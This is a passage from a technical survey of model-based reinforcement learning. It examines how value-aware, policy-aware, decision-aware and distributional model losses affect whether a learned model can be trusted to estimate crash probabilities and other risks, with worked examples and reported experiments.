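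The simplest remedy is to choose the property using part of the data and estimate it from the rest. Knowing something about the property's shape in advance can also help. Petrik and Russell show that if a function is known to rise or fall along a fixed order of the states, only about S groups matter instead of 2^S − 2. For 1,000 next states, about 2,000 samples then cover every such function, including those chosen afterwards. This would apply to a vehicle whose risk always falls as its distance from the nearest obstacle grows, if that distance fully describes the state.

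If the policy can be run safely, running it is a more direct way to estimate the reach probability. Each run either ends in a crash within the horizon or does not, so 740 independent runs estimate this probability to within 0.05 for a horizon of any length. However, the data cover only that policy, and running a dangerous policy may be unacceptable.

### Uncertainty sets shaped by a value function

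Developers who need a guaranteed minimum return often replace the single model with a set of plausible models, called an ambiguity set or uncertainty set, and compute the policy's return under the worst model in the set. If the set contains the true model with 95% confidence, this return is a lower bound on the true return with at least 95% confidence. But a set that contains the true model gives valid bounds for every property at once, so it has to be large, and the bound on the return may be very pessimistic.

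Petrik and Russell point out that the bound can be valid even if the set does not contain the true model. Let v be the value function from the worst-case calculation. The bound is valid as long as, for each state and action, the set contains some model whose average of v is no higher than the true average. In the three-outcome example, a set containing only the model (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) gives a lower bound of 6.5. The true expected value is 7, so the bound is valid even though the model is wrong.

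The true average is unknown, so Petrik and Russell use Bayesian statistics. They combine a prior distribution over possible transition probabilities with the data to get a posterior distribution, then use it to find the level g(v) that the true average of v exceeds with the required 95% confidence. The models with an average of at most g(v) form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the ambiguity set touches this half-space, its lowest average is at most g(v), and the bound holds with 95% confidence. They prove that if the set does not touch the half-space, the bound fails to reach this confidence. For a full environment, they divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among all the state-action pairs.

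The value function depends on the set, and the set depends on the value function. Their algorithm, RSVF, deals with this by trial and error:

1. Start with one candidate value function.
2. For each state and action, build the smallest L1 ball of models that touches the half-space of every candidate so far.
3. Find the best policy for the worst case in these balls, and its value function.
4. Stop if the balls already touch the half-spaces of this new function. Otherwise add it to the candidates and return to step 2.

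The loop may never end, so the implementation switches to an ordinary credible region, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence region, after 100 rounds.

Petrik and Russell tested RSVF on a single update with five possible next states, worth 1 to 5, using 200 simulated datasets of each size. They aimed for bounds that fail 5% of the time. Bounds from credible regions and from Hoeffding's inequality never failed, so they were too cautious, while RSVF's bounds were tighter and failed at about the intended rate. On RiverSwim, a small standard test with several steps, RSVF's bounds were again clearly tighter, but they never failed, so they too were more cautious than necessary.

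The possible saving grows with the number of next states. Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compared credible regions with the smallest set that gives a valid bound for each linear property separately. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied the result to transition models. With plenty of data, a credible region is wider in at least one direction by a factor of at least

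√(95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom) / 1.645,

where 1.645 is the 95th percentile of the standard normal distribution. The factor is 1.5 for three next states and about 20 for a thousand. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, making up a factor of 20 would take 400 times as much data.

At each Bellman update, Lobo and colleagues' algorithm computes the return under many models sampled from the posterior and keeps a low percentile, which avoids building sets. In a pest-control task with 50 states, the resulting policy had a low-percentile return of −4,577, compared with −6,013 for a standard credible region and −5,408 for a weighted one. In an inventory task, the algorithm scored 458, the standard region 370 and the weighted region 454, so weighting made up most of the difference.

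These smaller sets do not guarantee correct bounds on other properties. Suppose the posterior gives 95% confidence that the expected value in the three-outcome example is at least 6. A set containing only the model (0.2, 0.8, 0) gives that lower bound correctly, but its highest crash probability is 0, while the true one is 0.1. The largest set with the same lower bound contains every model whose expected value is at least 6. It contains the true model with 95% confidence, but its crash probabilities range from 0 to 0.4.

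One of Lobo and colleagues' examples looks more reassuring. An action has three outcomes with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and their average probabilities under the posterior are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. At 80% confidence, a credible region guarantees a return of only 0.025, while the percentile method gives 0.17 by the paper's estimate and 0.15 by exact calculation. If the third outcome is a crash, the exact bound also limits the crash probability to 0.08, because the two harmless outcomes have the same reward and the crash indicator is therefore a linear combination of the reward and a constant. If the harmless outcomes had different rewards, the bound on the return would limit the crash probability less tightly.

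Gupta's smallest set is more versatile because it gives a valid bound for any linear property, though only for one at a time. With plenty of data, it contains the true model about 74% of the time when there are three next states, and almost never when there are a thousand. Each bound still has 95% confidence, but a user who computes twenty bounds should expect about one to be wrong. Gupta also proves that the size advantage disappears if the set must cover even one particular convex quadratic function of the probabilities.

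The Bayesian approach seems to avoid the problem of properties chosen after seeing the data. Once the data are fixed, the value function computed from them is fixed too, and the posterior gives a probability for any claim about it. In the conference version of the paper, Russel and Petrik warn that the method does not work for users who need a frequentist guarantee, one that holds over repeated datasets whatever the true model is.

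The Bayesian guarantee also depends on how good the prior is. In the example with 477 unseen states, a standard uniform prior gives those states a total probability of 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.30, but the true figure is 0.477. That prior treats all distributions over the 1,000 states as equally plausible, and in most of those distributions some states are far more likely than others. Under this prior, a state's absence from the data is therefore evidence that the state is rare.

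To bound the crash probability as well as the return, a developer would have to build a second set from the functions u₀, u₁ and so on. Building that set requires the recorded transitions or the full posterior, and a model that keeps only the information needed to predict value contains neither.

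## Losses based on gradients, policies and decisions, 2020 to 2023

Maximum likelihood moves a model closer to the true probabilities, which tightens the error bound on every property. But developers usually judge a model by the reward an agent earns with it, and experiments in 2020 showed that more accurate predictions don't always lead to more reward. Value-aware losses were meant to solve this problem but had worked poorly in practice. Over the next three years, researchers tried to fix them or replaced them with losses based on the policy or the final decision.

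### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used the term "objective mismatch" for training a model to maximise the likelihood of the next state and then using it to maximise reward. They collected 1,000 models of cartpole, a pole-balancing task, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot runs. They compared each model's log-likelihood on recorded transitions with the average reward of a planner using it over ten trials.

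Models that assigned a higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour tended to yield more reward. Likelihood on data covering the whole range of states had no clear relationship with reward. One likely reason is that an average over all states includes errors in states the agent never visits.

The researchers also searched for changes to a trained cartpole model that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They adjusted only the last layer, about 1% of the model's parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a model with a good likelihood can lead to poor planning, but the experiment didn't measure how often ordinary training produces such a model.

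As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to an expert's path. The weighting helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Training only on points very close to the path made performance worse, because the planner's randomness took the agent into states the model had not learned.

### Why value-aware losses failed in continuous control

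A value-aware loss should avoid this mismatch because it penalises only errors that change the expected value. In *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) identified two reasons why IterVAML, which uses the current value estimate, did poorly with neural networks.

One problem is that the value estimate is unreliable away from the data. A neural network assigns a value to every state, including states the agent has never visited, so the transition model can achieve a low loss by predicting an impossible next state that happens to have the right value. When the agent updates its value estimate, the value of that state may change sharply, and the same prediction then has a high loss.

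Many different states can share the same value, so a loss that compares only values can be zero for any prediction with the same value as the real next state, however far apart the two states are. If the model learns to predict a distant state, it may be unable to correct the error when the value function changes.

Both problems appeared in a test with a simulated pendulum. A linear model remained stable under the value-aware loss. A network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons fitted the initial value function but diverged rapidly after the value function changed. It had learned to predict states the pendulum could not reach.

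### VaGraM

Voelcker and colleagues' alternative, VaGraM, never evaluates the value function at the predicted state. It uses the slope of the value function at the real next state s′ to estimate how much a small prediction error matters:

v(ŝ) − v(s′) ≈ Σⱼ gⱼ (ŝⱼ − s′ⱼ), where gⱼ = ∂v/∂sⱼ at s′.

Here ŝ is the predicted state, and j runs over the numbers that describe a state. Squaring this sum would give a loss, but errors in different numbers could still cancel. Suppose the slopes are 10 and 1, and the errors are 0.1 and −1. The sum is 10 × 0.1 − 1 × 1 = 0, so the loss would ignore both errors. VaGraM therefore squares each term before adding:

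loss = Σ over transitions Σⱼ gⱼ² (ŝⱼ − s′ⱼ)².

The two errors now give a loss of 1 + 1 = 2. This loss times the number of state dimensions is an upper bound on the loss that lets errors cancel. If no slope is zero, the loss for a transition is zero only when the model predicts the real next state.

The main tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, over 16 runs. With a full-sized model, VaGraM and maximum likelihood performed equally well. When the model was reduced to two layers of 64 neurons, the maximum-likelihood agent could not keep the robot upright, while VaGraM performed almost as well as before.

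Voelcker and colleagues then added irrelevant, hard-to-predict numbers to the state. Adding five made little difference to either method. With 15, they report that VaGraM still achieved some forward motion, while maximum likelihood did no better than a random policy. With 20, neither method could reliably stabilise the robot, because the value estimate no longer separated relevant from irrelevant numbers well enough.

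Results on standard tasks were less encouraging. After correcting a bug in their code, Voelcker and colleagues found that VaGraM matched maximum likelihood on two further tasks. It was unstable on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the slopes varied enormously between data points. Normalising the value network solved the problem on Ant but reduced performance on half-cheetah.

The slope of the value function can be misleading for risk estimates. If the value doesn't depend on whether a cyclist is nearby, the slope for that variable is zero, and the model can predict anything for it without penalty. The slope also describes only small changes. Suppose the value is nearly flat up to a wall and then drops abruptly. For a vehicle that stops one centimetre short of the wall, the slope is almost zero, so VaGraM barely penalises a model that predicts a collision. A smooth value network may turn the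 drop into a steep slope, but VaGraM caps the largest gradients to keep training stable.

### What latent models changed

In *λ-models*, Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) concluded that much of IterVAML's poor record came from the design of the model. Earlier tests had used models that predicted the next observation directly, whereas MuZero uses a latent model. When the researchers added an encoder and a consistency loss to IterVAML, it became stable and performed much like MuZero's loss.

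They then compared both methods with the consistency loss alone to measure how much the value-aware part contributed. Across three simulated running tasks, with eight runs each, the value-aware losses gave a decisive gain only for the humanoid, the hardest of the three. With smaller models on the two easier tasks, MuZero's loss gave a steady advantage, while IterVAML gave a less stable one. Much of the performance therefore came from the consistency loss, and the value-aware part helped most when the model was too small for the task.

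The paper also proves that a deterministic model can match the expected next value exactly, even in a random environment, if the state space is connected and the functions involved are continuous. In the three-outcome example, such a model could predict a single state worth 7 that never occurs. Voelcker and colleagues also found a bias in MuZero's loss when outcomes are random, which led to work in 2025 on calibrated losses.

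### Matching the policy gradient

Other methods avoid comparing values directly. Wei and colleagues sort 46 papers on objective mismatch into four groups: value equivalence, distribution correction, control as inference and differentiable planning. They place VaGraM in the value-equivalence group, together with a method that applies the same idea to policies.

Many agents improve a policy by changing its parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected total reward J fastest. This direction is the policy gradient. Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand (2020), in *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, train the model to reproduce it:

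loss = ‖ ∇J(θ) − ∇Ĵ(θ) ‖.

The agent estimates the policy gradient ∇J from real experience. To compute the model-based gradient ∇Ĵ, it simulates its policy in the model and evaluates the actions with a value estimate learned from real data. If the policy has ten parameters, the loss compares two gradients of only ten numbers each, however many transition probabilities the model contains.

Abachi and colleagues prove that the average shortfall of the resulting policies depends on this gradient error, the limits of the policy class and the number of updates. Under certain conditions, the extra error from using the model with a different policy grows in proportion to the change in θ, so a model trained for one policy remains useful for similar ones. This result gives little assurance about a very different policy, such as one written by a safety team.

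The experimental gains were limited. Wei and colleagues report that the method learned more slowly than maximum likelihood in a simple control problem, but did much better than maximum likelihood when the state contained irrelevant numbers. On more complex simulated robots, the two methods performed about equally, with or without irrelevant numbers.

In another version, the model also supplies the values of the actions. Suppose a vehicle brakes with probability π and otherwise swerves, and a single parameter controls π through the logistic function. The policy gradient is then

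π(1 − π) [ Q(brake) − Q(swerve) ].

Only the difference between the two values matters. A model could overstate both by the same amount and still give exactly the right gradient.

### Reweighting the data

Distribution correction keeps maximum likelihood but gives some transitions more weight. D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search*, designed such weights for improving a policy from a fixed dataset. The method takes states and actions from the data and uses the model only to estimate their values. The weight of the transition at step t is

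ωₜ = γᵗ × Πₗ [ π(aₗ | sₗ) / π_b(aₗ | sₗ) ] × Σₗ ‖ ∇ log π(aₗ | sₗ) ‖,

where l runs from 0 to t and π_b is the policy that collected the data. The discount factor γᵗ gives later transitions less weight. The product favours sequences that the current policy is likely to produce. If the old policy braked half the time and the new one brakes 90% of the time, each braking action multiplies the weight by 1.8 and each swerve by 0.2. The final sum favours transitions that follow actions whose probabilities the policy can still readily change.

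Wei and colleagues report that the method estimated gradients accurately in a grid world even though its model did not use the current state. It eventually achieved higher reward than ordinary maximum likelihood on two simulated robots.

These weights are relatively safe for estimating risk because they depend on what happened up to the action, but not on its outcome. A crash therefore counts as much as a harmless result of the same action. If the model class is rich enough and the data plentiful, the true probabilities still give the best fit wherever the weights are positive. With a limited model, the errors move to situations the current policy rarely reaches.

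Weights that depend on the outcome are more dangerous. Wei and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Haghgoo and colleagues that weights whole trajectories by their total reward. If the values in the three-outcome example are total rewards, the reweighted model assigns probabilities of 0.5 × 10/7 = 0.71 to A, 0.4 × 5/7 = 0.29 to B, and 0 to a crash.

The method then corrects the estimated return by multiplying each simulated reward by the ratio of the true to the modelled probability. This gives 0.7 × 10 = 7 for A and 1.4 × 5 = 7 for B. Every simulation therefore gives the exact expected value, which makes these weights attractive. But no simulation contains a crash, so the same correction cannot recover the crash probability.

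Control as inference, which treats planning as working out which events would probably have led to a good result, can also make a model deliberately optimistic. Wei and colleagues give the formula for the ideal model in a 2020 method by Chow and colleagues. This model multiplies the true probability of each next state by the exponential of that state's value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With values of 10, 5 and 0, the crash probability falls from one in ten to about one in 110,000. The method also rewards the policy for staying where the model is accurate, but that does not correct the model's risk estimate. In a related method from 2022, the learned model made goals appear closer than they were, which can help an agent find rare rewards.

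### Differentiating through the planner

Differentiable planning calculates how a small change to the model would affect the planner's result, then changes the model to improve that result. Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, call their version optimal model design (OMD). In its basic form, each update has four steps:

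1. Use the current model to compute the action values Q.
2. Turn these values into a policy that favours actions with higher values.
3. Estimate how changes to that policy would affect the real reward.
4. Trace this effect back through Q to the model's parameters, and adjust them.

The fourth step looks expensive, because computing Q can take hundreds of Bellman updates. The implicit function theorem avoids tracing through them all. If f(θ, w) = 0 defines the planner's final answer w for model parameters θ, then

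dw/dθ = −(∂f/∂w)⁻¹ (∂f/∂θ).

For example, suppose a vehicle receives a reward of 1 at every step while it survives, its modelled survival probability per step is θ, and γ = 0.9. Its value w satisfies w − 1 − 0.9θw = 0. At θ = 0.9, w is 5.26 and the formula gives a slope of 24.9, so raising θ by 0.01 raises w by about 0.25.

For larger problems, Nikishin and colleagues replaced the inverse with the identity matrix and saw no benefit from computing the inverse more exactly. They also reduced the number of samples needed by using the Bellman error on real transitions, instead of the real reward, as the training target.

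The OMD paper proves that the method's value error is at most ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the model's largest error in one Bellman update. Its bound for maximum likelihood contains 1/(1 − γ)², but the gap can be smaller than it looks, because ε includes errors in long-term value and so can itself grow with 1/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the two bounds are the same for a given error in the transition probabilities. OMD's advantage is that it can make ε small without making every probability accurate.

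The cartpole experiments are the clearest evidence that a model can predict poorly and still lead to good decisions. With very small networks, OMD's error in predicting the next state was higher than that of a randomly initialised network, yet its agents received more reward than those using maximum likelihood. In one run with a single hidden unit, the agent reached the optimal score of 500 even though its model predicted an almost constant cart velocity and unrealistic cart positions. A developer would have no reason to trust this model's estimate of how often the cart leaves its track.

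In a separate example with two states and two actions, OMD found a model with the same optimal action values as the environment but very different transitions. The learned transitions were deterministic, although the environment's were random. Nikishin and colleagues see this freedom to learn different transitions as an advantage, since the simpler model may be easier to learn.

### Right decisions with wrong numbers

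If a model is trained only on the decisions it leads to, even its values may be wrong. Suppose a vehicle must brake or swerve, and receives a reward of 10 if it avoids a crash and 0 otherwise. Braking leads to a crash with probability 0.05 and swerving with probability 0.3, so their true values are 9.5 and 7. The table compares four models.

| Model | Crash probability if braking | Crash probability if swerving | Difference in value | Choice | True value of the choice |
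|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2.5 | brake | 9.5 |
| Both risks too high | 0.35 | 0.60 | 2.5 | brake | 9.5 |
| Both risks nearly zero | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01 | brake | 9.5 |
| Wrong only about swerving | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.1 | swerve | 7.0 |

The first three models lead to the same action and earn the same reward, so a reward-based test cannot distinguish them. If a thousand vehicles brake, about 50 will crash, but the second model predicts 350 crashes and the third predicts one. The fourth model fails the test even though its crash probability for braking is correct.

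Comparing policy gradients rules out the third model, because its difference in value between braking and swerving is wrong, but it can't rule out the second. A model passes this comparison with any crash probability from 0 to 0.75 for braking, as long as the probability for swerving is 0.25 higher.

A correct choice between braking and swerving shows only that the model ranked the two actions correctly, not that its predicted crash probability is accurate. A certifier therefore needs to compare that probability with observed crash frequencies or another reliable estimate of the risk.

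Correcting one number can also make the decisions worse. If an engineer changes the second model's estimate for swerving from 0.60 to the true 0.30 but leaves braking at 0.35, the vehicle will start to swerve. Wei and colleagues raise the same concern about editing decision-aware models, whose errors may compensate for one another.

Decisions reveal more about a probability when one option has a known payoff. Suppose the vehicle can also park for a certain reward of 9. If it plans with a model whose rewards are correct and chooses to brake rather than park, the model's crash probability for braking must be below 0.1. If it would park for a certain reward of 9.6, that probability must be above 0.04. A tester could narrow the range further by varying the payoff, but an ordinary benchmark has one fixed reward.

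*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that objective mismatch is often acceptable when an agent has a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes. 2026 projects such as Newt and the grid-world study by Wang, Fan and Huang still train or test models by how useful they are for making decisions.

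## Why matching expected value is not enough for risk, 2023

The losses described so far train a model for the expected total reward, or for the decisions that maximise it. Many users also care how bad the worst outcomes are. In *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) proved that a model that gets every expected value right is not, in general, enough for planning that takes this risk into account.

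### Risk measures

The return of a run is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent receives in it. If the environment or the policy is random, the return varies from run to run, and the value function gives only its mean. A risk measure converts the whole distribution of returns into one number for the agent to maximise. The mean itself is the simplest case. The mean-variance criterion subtracts a penalty for variability:

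mean − λ × variance, with λ > 0.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level τ is the average return in the worst share τ of runs. In symbols,

CVaR_τ = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ F⁻¹(u) du,

where F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile, the level that the return stays at or below in a share u of runs. At τ = 1 the CVaR equals the mean.

In the three-outcome example, suppose that the values 10, 5 and 0 are the actual returns after A, B and a crash. The worst 20% of runs then consist of the 10% that crash and another 10% that end in B, so the CVaR at 20% is 2.5. The four models with the right expected value give different answers:

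| Model | P(crash) | Mean | Variance | CVaR at 10% | CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crashes | 0 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| True probabilities | 0.1 | 7 | 11 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Crashes doubled | 0.2 | 7 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes tripled | 0.3 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

Models can have the same value for a risk measure and still have different crash probabilities. The last three models have the same mean and the same CVaR at 10%, but their crash probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.3.

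### The one-state example

Kastner and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has one state, two actions, and a discount factor of 1/2. Action a always earns 0, and action b earns 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the model, both actions always earn 0. Every policy has value 0 in both the environment and the model, so the model satisfies proper value equivalence, the condition that guarantees optimal planning for expected reward.

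An agent that always chooses b receives a return of ±1 ± 1/2 ± 1/4 and so on. The first coin flip determines whether the return lies in the upper or lower half of the interval from −2 to 2, and each later flip selects half of the remaining range. The flips therefore work like binary digits, and the return is uniform on [−2, 2].

Its u-quantile is 4u − 2, which gives a CVaR of 2τ − 2. At τ = 10%, the CVaR is −1.8 in the environment and 0 in the model. The variance is 4/3, so with λ = 0.5 the mean-variance criterion is −0.67 in the environment and 0 in the model. A risk-averse agent should choose a, but a planner using the model scores the actions equally.

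The tie isn't essential. If b earned 0.01 more on average, the planner would strictly prefer it in the model. This would raise mean return by 0.02, but the CVaR at 10% in the environment would be −1.78.

### What correct values guarantee about risk

In general, planning in a properly value-equivalent model is always safe only for risk measures that depend on the mean return alone. Any other risk measure prefers some distribution to another with the same mean. The proof uses an environment with one state and a discount factor of 0, where action a draws its reward from the less preferred distribution and action b from the preferred one. A model that replaces both rewards with their common mean has all the right values, but in it the two actions are equally good. An agent planning with this model could therefore choose a, which is the wrong action in the environment.

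Kastner and colleagues also state that the risk measure must increase with the mean. This requirement is sensible but doesn't follow from their assumptions, because a model with correct values would work equally well for finding the policy with the lowest mean.

A particular model may still happen to get the risks right. The theorem only says that correct values don't ensure it.

How much can an agent lose? The paper answers for spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles, with weights that never increase from the worst returns to the best. CVaR at 10% puts all its weight on the worst tenth. In the first version of the paper, Kastner and colleagues consider measures that give no weight to the best share ε of returns, and show that for some environment and some properly value-equivalent model the loss is at least

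ε · R_max / (1 − γ),

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. For CVaR at 10%, ε is 0.9. With R_max = 1 and γ = 1/2 the bound is 1.8, exactly the gap in the one-state example.

The proof of the formula uses the coin-flip environment, so it covers only γ = 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the formula would give a gap of 9, but the gap in the same environment is about 4 because more of the coin flips cancel out.

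A revised version of the paper allows the best returns a small weight of up to δ and gives the bound as ε(1 − δ(1 − ε))R_max/(1 − γ). This is wrong for the mean (δ = 1), because the bound is positive even though a model with correct values loses nothing on the mean. The proof uses weights that add up to more than 1. Correcting them gives ε(1 − δ)R_max/(1 − γ), which is zero for the mean and matches the first version when δ = 0.

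### Matching whole return distributions

The obvious fix is to make the model reproduce the whole distribution of returns. Kastner and colleagues replace the Bellman operator with its distributional version, which takes a random return from the next state, multiplies it by γ and adds the reward. Two models are distribution equivalent if this operator gives the same result in both for every policy and return distribution in chosen sets. Proper distribution equivalence requires both models to have the same return distribution for every policy.

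For any risk measure, a policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the environment, because every policy has the same score in both. For some risk measures, the best policy has to remember past rewards, so no policy that looks only at the current state is optimal. In that case, the model still ranks the memoryless policies correctly.

The distributions are hard to compute. In the one-state example, if the return starts at 0, one update for action b gives two possible returns, −1 and 1. A second update gives four (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5), and after twenty there are about a million. Practical algorithms have to compress the result after each update, for example into a fixed number of quantiles, so they never have the full distribution and can't train a model to match it.

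### Matching chosen statistics

The practical version, which Kastner and colleagues call statistical functional equivalence, matches only certain statistics of the return, such as its mean and its second moment (the mean of the squared return). If the mean is the only statistic matched, statistical functional equivalence reduces to value equivalence.

"Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning" proves that a model with the right return statistics for every policy supports optimal planning for any risk measure that is a weighted sum of those statistics plus a constant. The same argument works for any other function of the statistics, including the mean-variance criterion. That criterion is not a weighted sum of moments, because the variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean, but a model that matches both moments is enough to plan optimally for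 it.

The training loss measures how far the true statistics change when the model updates them:

loss = Σ over policies ‖ s_π − (statistics after k updates in the model, starting from s_π) ‖².

For the policy that always chooses b, the true mean is 0 and the true second moment is 4/3. One update in the faulty model gives a second moment of 0 + (1/2)² × 4/3 = 1/3. The loss for this policy is (4/3 − 1/3)² = 1, whereas a loss on the mean alone would be 0.

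Moments are convenient because those at one step can be computed from those at the next. CVaR lacks this property. If an action leads with equal probability to a safe state and a dangerous one, the worst 10% of outcomes may be the worst 20% of those in the dangerous state, so knowing each state's CVaR at 10% is not enough. The algorithm must then choose a full distribution that fits the statistics it has, such as the paper's example of a normal distribution with the right mean and variance. For the coin-flip return, this normal distribution gives a CVaR at 10% of −2.03 instead of −1.8.

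Researchers have continued to study which statistics an algorithm can handle. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) examines which statistics an algorithm can update from samples without bias. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) develops planning methods for statistics beyond the mean.

### The experiments

Kastner and colleagues first tested the idea in three small grid worlds:

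- In a version of Four Rooms, the agent slips 20% of the time. Some squares pay a small reward when it moves as intended and a large penalty when it slips. With rewards of 0.3 and −1, for instance, the mean would be 0.04, so an agent that maximises the mean would walk through.
- In Windy Cliffs, the agent walks along a cliff and moves in a random direction a third of the time. It receives −1 for falling and 1 for reaching the goal.
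- In Frozen Lake, an 8-by-8 grid, the agent moves as intended only a third of the time. It receives −1 for falling into a hole and 1 for reaching the goal.

One experiment used 1,000 random policies to train two models, a value-equivalent model and one that matched the first two moments of the return. Planning in each model produced a policy optimized for conditional value at risk (CVaR), which was then run 1,000 times. The whole procedure was repeated 20 times. In all three environments, the policy from the two-moment model had a higher CVaR at the 50% level than the policy from the value-equivalent model.

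This result goes beyond the theory, because two moments don't generally determine a CVaR. Suppose a crash has probability 0.1 and gives a return of 4, while every other run returns 7.33. A model that predicts returns of 6 and 8 with equal probability has the same mean, 7, and the same variance, 1. But it never predicts a crash, so its CVaR at 10% is 6 instead of 4.

Frozen Lake is an easier case because a run can end only with a reward of −1, 0 or 1. Without discounting, the mean and second moment of the return determine the probability of each result. If the mean is 0.3 and the second moment is 0.9, the agent falls into a hole with probability (0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.3. Success in Frozen Lake is therefore weak evidence of success in environments with many possible returns.

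The theory also assumes that the model is right for every policy, but the 1,000 training policies were random and probably included few that avoid risk. Kastner and colleagues list the choice of policies and error bounds for other risk measures as open problems.

The second test, which the researchers call large-scale, was an option-trading task. The agent decides when to exercise an option based on the stock price and the time left. Training used simulated prices, and evaluation used real prices of 10 Dow Jones stocks from 2016 to 2019. The researchers added a learned model to an existing agent that estimates quantiles of its return, and trained it for ten CVaR levels with 10,000 steps of experience and 10 repetitions.

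The agent with the statistics-based model did significantly better than the original agent at all levels below about 80%. A value-equivalent model performed poorly at low levels, as expected from the theory. The statistics-based model's advantage over maximum likelihood was larger when six irrelevant numbers were added to the state than when two were added. These results are useful for limited models, but the task had only two relevant numbers and was much simpler than driving.

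### Naming the risk before training

A developer who uses this method has to choose the statistics before training, just as a developer using a value-aware loss has to choose the functions. The same is true of newer work on decision-focused learning, which trains a predictor by the quality of the decisions it leads to. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) notes that most such methods minimise average regret, the shortfall from the best possible decision. The paper's own method minimises the average of the worst regrets, and its new test problems show that the two goals can favour different solutions. A predictor trained this way is suited to the chosen tail of regret, but the training does not ensure that it suits another hazard.

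The choice of reward matters as much as the choice of statistic, because even proper distribution equivalence covers only the distribution of the return. In the earlier level-crossing example, the return from the road is exactly 5.26 both in reality and in the model, so the return distributions are identical, but the probability of reaching the crossing is 1 in reality and 0 in the model. A developer who wants the model to capture that probability must include the crossing in the reward or add a separate signal for it.

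*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) does not require the reward to be specified in advance. For a given policy, it learns a distribution over how the agent's discounted future time divides among the states. A user can then compute the return distribution for a new reward. In one test, on a reward left out of training, it correctly found that one policy had the higher mean return and another the higher CVaR at 40%. With an exact distribution, the probability of spending any time in a crash state would also be the probability of ever reaching it. This flexibility requires learning far more than a value, separately for each policy.

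The planner must also use the distribution of returns. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) notes that tree search of the kind used in MuZero averages returns, so it can't distinguish two actions with equal means even if their CVaRs are 5 and 0. The paper's search method stores a return distribution for each action, and its error falls as one over the square root of the number of simulations. More simulations won't correct errors in the distribution the model has learned.

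The right risk measure does not make up for missing data either. *Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* observes that model-based theory typically assumes a model class containing the true transition model. Even with such a class, the data may contain no crash. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tested this with a simulated car that can take a short route through three hazards or a longer, safe detour. The short route has the better expected reward but ends in a crash in about 27% of drives, consistent with a 10% risk at each hazard. A planner that optimised CVaR with maximum-likelihood estimates still took the short route as long as the data contained no crash, because it estimated the crash probability as zero. A planner that considered a set of plausible probabilities took the detour throughout.

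## Testing MuZero's model on unseen policies and tasks, 2021 to 2024

Kastner and colleagues showed what a model can get wrong even when all its values are right. Trained models also get some values wrong. MuZero's model, designed by Schrittwieser and colleagues, learns only from recorded play, so it may be wrong even about reward when an agent does something rare in the recordings. Jinke He and colleagues at Delft University of Technology measured these errors in *What model does MuZero learn?*. Researchers at DeepMind had already tested MuZero on unseen game levels and new robot tasks in 2021.

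### Measuring errors under different policies

He and colleagues trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout (though an appendix lists only ten random seeds for Breakout). In Lunar Lander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently and loses reward for crashing. The researchers saved each agent's networks at several points during training.

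For a sequence of h actions from a given state, they defined the value prediction error as

| Σₖ γᵏ rₖ − Σₖ γᵏ r̂ₖ |, for k = 0, …, h − 1.

The first sum contains the real rewards. The model computes the second by encoding the starting state and then applying its dynamics function h times. Neither sum includes the value network's estimate of later rewards, so the error comes from the model alone.

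The error for a policy is the absolute value of the average difference over the action sequences that the policy would take in the real environment. This is a lenient measure. If the model overestimates one sequence by 2 and underestimates an equally likely one by 2, the policy's error is 0.

MuZero's loss also directly trains the model to predict reward. The tests therefore show how much a change of behaviour affects the model's accuracy on a property it was trained to predict. There is no reason to expect the model to stay more accurate on properties outside the loss.

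Even for the policy that collected the data, the error rose steadily with the horizon. It was close to zero at the shortest horizons and largest at the longest, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. MuZero unrolls its model for the same number of steps in training, so its loss covers all of these horizons. He and colleagues conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for the agent's own policy.

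The researchers then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, which has two available actions, and of four actions in the other two environments, which have four. This gives 256 sequences per state in each environment. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This held in all three environments and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's policy became more deterministic.

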